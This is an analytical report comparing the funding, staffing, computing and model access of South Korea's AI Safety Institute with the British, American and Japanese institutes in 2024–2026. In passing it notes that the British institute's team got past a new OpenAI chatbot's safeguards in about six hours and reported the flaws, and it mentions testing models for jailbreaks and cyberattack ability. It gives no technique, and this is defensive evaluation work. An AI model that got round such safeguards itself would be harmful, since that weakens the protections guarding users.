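The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026. The science ministry received 29.7 trillion won, including 9.4 trillion for AI, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026). The ministry had asked for 29.65 trillion, so the Assembly barely changed the total. The article mentions neither the institute nor safety spending, so it is unclear whether lawmakers acted on Lee's complaint. They could have doubled the 27.4 billion won without visibly changing totals this large. The ministry's September figure for its proposed AI budget and the figure Lee used in October differ by 9.7 billion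 won, which is more than the institute's entire 2025 budget.

The other possible source of new staff is a safety plan that the ministry promised for December 2026. On 30 September it announced that a working group of about 25 people from companies, industry associations, universities and public bodies, including Korea AISI, would help prepare the plan, provisionally titled the "national AI safety ecosystem master plan". The group would review draft strategies for managing AI safety nationally, responding to the risks of the most advanced AI, and making AI safe in daily life (김, 2026, *정부, AI 안전 종합계획 마련…12월 수립 목표*). A ministry official, Lee Jin-su, said the country needed to strengthen its ability to respond to advanced AI, which would be an obvious argument for a larger institute, but the announcement contained no figures for staff or money.

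The ministry does not appear to have published the plan by 3 December, though it had until the end of the month. The Assembly had already voted on the 2027 budget. Unless the ministry's budget proposal included new posts for the institute, the ministry would have to move money from something else to fund them, ask for a supplementary budget, or wait until 2028, after Kim's term as director has ended.

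## How did its resources compare with those of the British, American and Japanese institutes?

In 2026 Korea AISI's budget was about a fourteenth of the British institute's and about two-thirds of the American institute's. Korea AISI had about 30 people, roughly as many as the American and Japanese institutes, while the British institute had about 200. Press comparisons often make the gap with Britain look wider because they compare a multi-year British fund with one year's Korean budget, or all of the British institute's staff with the six people who test models in South Korea.

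### The four institutes at two dates

The table converts currencies at 1,380 won to the dollar, 1,840 to the pound and 9.2 to the yen. These are close to the 2025 and 2026 rates, and the table uses them for both dates so that currency movements do not look like changes in funding. In 2024 the pound was worth less in won. 유 and colleagues converted it at about 1,600, which would make the British sums about 13 per cent smaller.

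| Institute | Date | Host | Money | Staff | What the numbers count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Late 2024 | DSIT, a ministry | £100 million (184 billion won) | About 130 | A start-up fund, not a yearly budget; all staff |
| Britain | 2026 | Cabinet Office | About £66 million (121 billion won) | About 200 | One year's budget; all staff, more than 100 of them technical |
| United States | Late 2024 | NIST, a standards agency | $10 million (13.8 billion won) | Unclear | One fiscal year |
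| United States | 2026 | NIST | $10 million (13.8 billion won) | 34 | One fiscal year; "related" staff, not defined |
| Japan | Late 2024 | IPA, a public agency | ¥380 million (3.5 billion won) | Unclear | A supplementary budget only |
| Japan | 2026 | IPA | More than 80 billion won (¥8.7 billion) | 31 | "Related" spending, including a supplementary budget; staff include people who also hold other posts |
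| South Korea | Late 2024 | ETRI, a research institute | Unknown for 2024; 7.6 billion won for 2025 | 8, plus the director | One year's budget; all on loan from ETRI |
| South Korea | 2026 | ETRI | 8.9 billion won | 30, in September 2025 | One year's budget; all researchers, 20 of them regular |

The budget years also do not quite match. South Korea's starts in January, Britain's and Japan's in April, and the United States' in October of the previous year.

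Only Britain's AI Security Institute changed hosts. The government moved it from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to the Cabinet Office, but three months later, in October 2026, its home page still described it as a directorate of its old department.

### What did Britain's £100 million cover?

Britain started its institute with £100 million and has since given it much more. Research Professional News (2024) reported the £100 million in public funding in the week of the Seoul summit, but did not say how many years it would cover.

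CFG gives two versions of the British institute's funding. In its list of key findings, Britain has "£100 million secured until 2030", which would come to roughly £15 million a year. In its funding section, the £100 million is an initial investment, and the government has also promised to keep paying the 2024/25 amount every year until 2030. The second version is more likely to be right. A budget of £15 million would have left an institute with 130 people little for anything but salaries, and Japan's Cabinet Office also calls the £100 million an initial budget in a sheet comparing the British, American and Japanese institutes.

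At least three later figures for British funding have been published. *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint, gives two of them, a £240 million government grant in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million. The grant would last more than three and a half years at that rate, so it almost certainly covers several years. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express in May 2026, puts government backing at £360 million. That is slightly more than the original £100 million and the £240 million together, so it is probably a running total. Only the £66 million is useful for comparison with one year of Korean spending.

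The American institute received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024, when it opened, to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CFG notes that this funding depends on Congress every year, which makes it less secure than Britain's funding.

Japan's budget is the hardest to determine. The Cabinet Office sheet lists ¥380 million from the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 and leaves out any regular budget. That is about ¥12 million for each of the institute's 31 people, enough for a salary and very little else. The institute probably had other funding, and other bodies were probably paying many of the salaries.

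### Britain and South Korea, per year and per head

Britain's £100 million (184 billion won) was a start-up fund rather than a yearly budget, so it is not directly comparable with Korea AISI's first full-year budget of 7.6 billion won. Comparing the two makes Britain appear to have had 24 times as much money.

Using one year for each country, 2026, gives a better result:

1. **Per year.** Britain's £66 million is about 121 billion won. South Korea's budget was 8.9 billion won, or about £4.8 million. Britain had 13.6 times as much.
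2. **People.** Britain had about 200 staff and South Korea about 30, although the Korean count is a year older. Britain had 6.7 times as many.
3. **Per head.** Britain's budget comes to £330,000 per person, or 607 million won. South Korea's comes to 297 million won, or about £161,000. Britain had twice as much.

Britain's fourteenfold advantage in spending comes mostly from its larger staff. Its institute employs nearly seven times as many people as Korea's and spends about twice as much on each.

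The per-head figure is rough. The British institute gives grants to outside researchers, so some of the £330,000 is not spent on its own staff or computers. The Korean budget may not pay for everyone in the headcount. If it covered only the 20 regular researchers, South Korea would be spending 445 million won on each, and Britain would be spending only about a third more per head.

The same calculation gives $294,000, or about 406 million won, for each of the American institute's 34 people. That is more than South Korea spends per head, but the difference is not large given how uncertain the counts are.

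### How many people work at the British institute?

Published counts of the British staff range from 100 to 200, and they don't rise steadily over time:

| Date of count | Reported by | Number |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 유 and colleagues | About 100, some 30 of them technical experts |
| November 2024 | Asia Business Daily | About 130 in total |
| September 2025 | Kim Myuhng-joo | 100 full-time staff |
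| September 2025 | Japan's Cabinet Office | More than 200, of whom 90 specialists |
| May 2026 | The Indian Express | Roughly 100 employees |
| September 2026 | 김 | About 200, more than 100 of them technical |

Britain's institute almost certainly did not shrink, although Asia Business Daily reported that it had 130 people and Kim gave ZDNet Korea a figure of 100 ten months later. The Japanese sheet, which describes the same month as Kim's interview, lists more than 200 people and a target of 300.

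The lower numbers are most likely counts of technical staff. Kim's 100 and The Indian Express's "roughly 100" are both close to the 90 specialists in the Japanese sheet and the 100 or more technical staff in 김's article. But Kim said "full-time staff", so he may have meant a different category or been quoting a round number from memory.

The ratio of British to South Korean institute staff depends heavily on who is counted. It is about 200 to 30 for all staff and more than 100 to six for people who test models. The second ratio is unfair to South Korea, since Britain's technical staff presumably include researchers who develop safeguards and new testing methods, while the Korean six are only the evaluators. Korea AISI also had about ten people in its research lab in September 2025. Adding them gives about 16 and a ratio of a little over six to one, much the same as for total staff.

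### The comparison of September 2026

Lee Jeong-heon, a Democratic Party lawmaker on the National Assembly's science committee, released the most widely reported comparison on 28 September 2026. His office prepared it using documents from the science ministry and Korea AISI. Just over a week later, his party colleague Lee Ju-hee criticised the ministry's safety spending at a hearing.

The headline of Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (2026) gives Britain 200 safety evaluators, the United States 34 and South Korea "only" six. 김's longer account makes clear that these are different kinds of number:

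- **South Korea's six** are the technical testers in one office. The evaluation office had seven people, and the lawmaker's office left out one who works on law and standards.
- **Britain's 200** is the institute's whole staff. The 100 or more technical people among them are the closer match for the Korean six.
- **The American 34** are "related personnel". The article does not say whether this covers everyone at the centre or only its testers.
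- **Japan's 31**, which the headline omits, is the same number as in the Japanese Cabinet Office's sheet. There it includes people who also hold posts at the IPA or at RIKEN, a national research institute.

If the lawmaker's office had counted South Korea's staff the way it counted Britain's, the total would have been about 30, on a par with the United States and Japan, and the headline would have been much less alarming. The smaller figure of six suited Lee Jeong-heon's argument for a law giving the institute its own budget and control over hiring. That figure is still real, though, and six people is very few to test models for hacking ability, biological risks and weak safeguards, which is the work Kim lists for them.

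The matching figure of 31 also suggests that Japan's headcount was not new. The Cabinet Office sheet describes Britain as of September 2025, so the Japanese figure could have been up to a year out of date when the lawmaker's office used it.

The lawmaker's office put the South Korean institute's 2026 budget at 8.9 billion won, and gave about 121.6 billion for Britain, 23.2 billion for the United States and more than 80 billion for Japan. The South Korean figure is 17 per cent above the 2025 budget. The British figure matches £66 million at the exchange rate used here. The American figure is higher than the $10 million that FedScoop reports, which would be 13.8 billion won. The office may have added money from elsewhere in NIST, or counted a sum that Congress had not yet approved, but the article doesn't explain the difference. The American institute had about one and a half times South Korea's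 budget by FedScoop's figure, and more than two and a half times by the office's.

Both figures could soon be out of date. The United States planned to expand its staff from 34 to 80, and Japan from 31 to 60 during 2026 and eventually to 200. A bill to make the American centre permanent in law would provide $20 million a year, according to FedScoop. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thought the centre needed closer to $100 million. He proposed that sum in committee, then withdrew the proposal because nobody could yet say what the centre would need.

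### Computers and access to models

The budgets leave out most of the computing. In September 2026, Korea AISI was using five servers with GPUs, the chips that run large AI models. Two of the servers were rented from a private cloud company. Lee Jeong-heon's office judged this too little to test models without safeguards or the very largest models, which have a trillion or more parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

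Britain's institute has priority access to national computing worth £1.5 billion. 유 and colleagues reported the same sum in 2024, about 2.4 trillion won, and linked it to Britain's programmes for research computing and a new supercomputer. The £1.5 billion is the value of machines that the institute shares with other researchers, so it should not be added to the £66 million. But access to them lets the institute run tests that its own budget could not pay for. South Korea's institute also borrows computing, from ETRI and Gwangju, on a much smaller scale.

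Britain's institute also has better access to AI companies' models. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Indian Express. Its team also got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and reported the weaknesses to the company. The institute signed a research agreement with Microsoft in May, and by October it was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon (ZDNet Korea).

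Staff, computing and access probably reinforce one another. Companies have more reason to share a model with an institute whose testers can find something useful, and good testers would rather work where they can get access to new models. If so, South Korea is further behind than a comparison of budgets would show, and extra money would take time to produce results.

Kim nevertheless wants a prominent international role for the institute. He told ZDNet Korea that if the United States and China ever needed a third country to test their models, South Korea would volunteer. In August 2026 he also told British officials that his institute would take an active part in joint international evaluations. ZDNet Korea described third-country testing as still an idea, and said that South Korea would first need the technical skill to test the most advanced models and the trust of other countries. With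 six evaluators and five servers, the institute seems unlikely to be able to do such testing.

### Why did Britain have so much more?

Asia Business Daily attributed Britain's advantage in hiring to salaries of up to 200 million won a year, about £109,000 at the rate used here. This is a reported maximum, so it is a poor guide to ordinary pay. Without Korea AISI's pay scale, outsiders cannot tell how far behind it was.

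Pay is a problem for the American institute too. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the experts who test models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted to recruit them for limited "tours of duty" in government. Some people accept lower pay because they want to do the work. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old Harvard graduate who leads the British institute's team that attacks models, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco.

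ZDNet Korea reports criticism that the institute's place inside ETRI restricts its control over hiring and its ability to secure a budget. Lee Jeong-heon proposed amending the AI Basic Act to make the institute legally independent, with its own powers over staff and money.

The foreign institutes only partly support this argument. None of them is legally independent, and the best-funded of the four, the British institute, was also the closest to ministers. CFG credits its speed partly to Rishi Sunak's strong support. Independence would let Korea AISI create posts and set salaries without asking ETRI, but it would not by itself bring more money. Placing Korea AISI inside the ministry with a separate budget line would be closer to what Britain did, but Lee did not propose this.

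Britain's earlier start only partly explains its larger staff. The British institute had about 100 people in January 2024, nine months after the government announced the taskforce that became the institute. South Korea's had 30 after a little over nine months.

Britain's economy is roughly twice the size of South Korea's. If the two governments gave AI safety equal priority, Britain might spend twice as much on it, not 14 times as much.

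The remaining difference is in priorities. Britain decided in 2023 that the state should test the most advanced models itself, and funded that work. South Korea's government gave its institute a wide list of duties and enough money to start on them. The Japanese and American budgets of 2024 suggest that Britain's funding was unusually high among the four, rather than South Korea's being unusually low.

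### New names and new remits in 2025

Two of the four institutes changed their names and their work in 2025, which affects any comparison made after that year.

Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name in February 2025. ZDNet Korea explains the change as a shift from issues such as bias to national security and crime, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and the sexual abuse of children. The government granted the institute the £240 million in the same year that its scope narrowed.

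The American institute's budget stayed at $10 million when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. President Donald Trump had opposed government intervention in AI development and had removed the Biden administration's rules, which he saw as a threat to American competitiveness with China.

The American centre's work changed again in May 2026, when the Trump administration decided that the centre would evaluate new models before their release. Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026) attributes the reversal to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had kept from the public because of its ability to find security flaws. In July the centre evaluated whether GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, could help with cyberattacks, posed biological risks or had weak safeguards. The model is open, so Korea AISI could have tested it too if it had had enough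 people and computers.

These changes make the gap in testing wider than the gap in total funding. Most of Britain's £66 million now goes to a fairly narrow group of dangers, while South Korea's 8.9 billion won has to cover some of the same dangers as well as the rest of Korea AISI's much broader remit.

### Is Japan the closer comparison?

Japan's institute was the closest comparison when Korea AISI opened and for about a year afterwards. Both were new units inside existing public bodies, relied on borrowed staff and had almost the same headcount, at 31 and 30. The Japan AI Safety Institute reported in August 2025 that many of its people were on loan from government and private companies. Japan's Cabinet Office described the institute's money and staff as overwhelmingly smaller than those of Britain and the United States, a complaint Korean lawmakers would make about their own institute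 a year later. The office wanted to pool people and funds from industry, government and universities to close the gap.

South Korea's 7.6 billion won for 2025 was about twice the ¥380 million in Japan's supplementary budget, the only Japanese figure for fiscal 2024. Including Japan's regular budget would narrow the difference or reverse it.

Japan's institute mostly wrote guidance, which costs less than the model testing South Korea's institute was meant to do. Although the two had similar headcounts, South Korea's was therefore less well resourced for its task.

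Much of Japan's money passes through the institute to contractors. Under a plan for fiscal 2025, Japan's Cabinet Office transfers programme funds to the economy ministry, which gives them to the IPA for the safety institute. The institute then hires companies to write guides on AI agents for particular industries, such as healthcare and robotics, and to build tools and benchmarks that test for bias, false information, jailbreaks and security weaknesses. The Cabinet Office also wants the results to lead to a scheme for certifying AI as safe and to more private investment in AI. An institute that contracts out its work needs fewer staff, so its budget per head is a poor guide to what its own people earn or how well equipped they are.

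By 2026 the difference in resources between the two had grown. If the lawmaker's figures are right, Japan's spending had passed 80 billion won, about nine times South Korea's, and its planned staff of 60 would be twice as large. The spending figure covers "related" spending, so some of it may never reach the institute, and the hiring may slip, as several of Japan's early deadlines did. But both countries were worried about the same gap with Britain, and Japan responded with a large increase in money, while the Korean institute's budget rose by 1.3 billion won.

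In 2026 the American centre was closer to South Korea's in size, with 34 people and a budget about one and a half times as large. Its other advantages included the NIST staff around it and American AI companies willing to sign testing agreements. It too was planning to more than double its staff.
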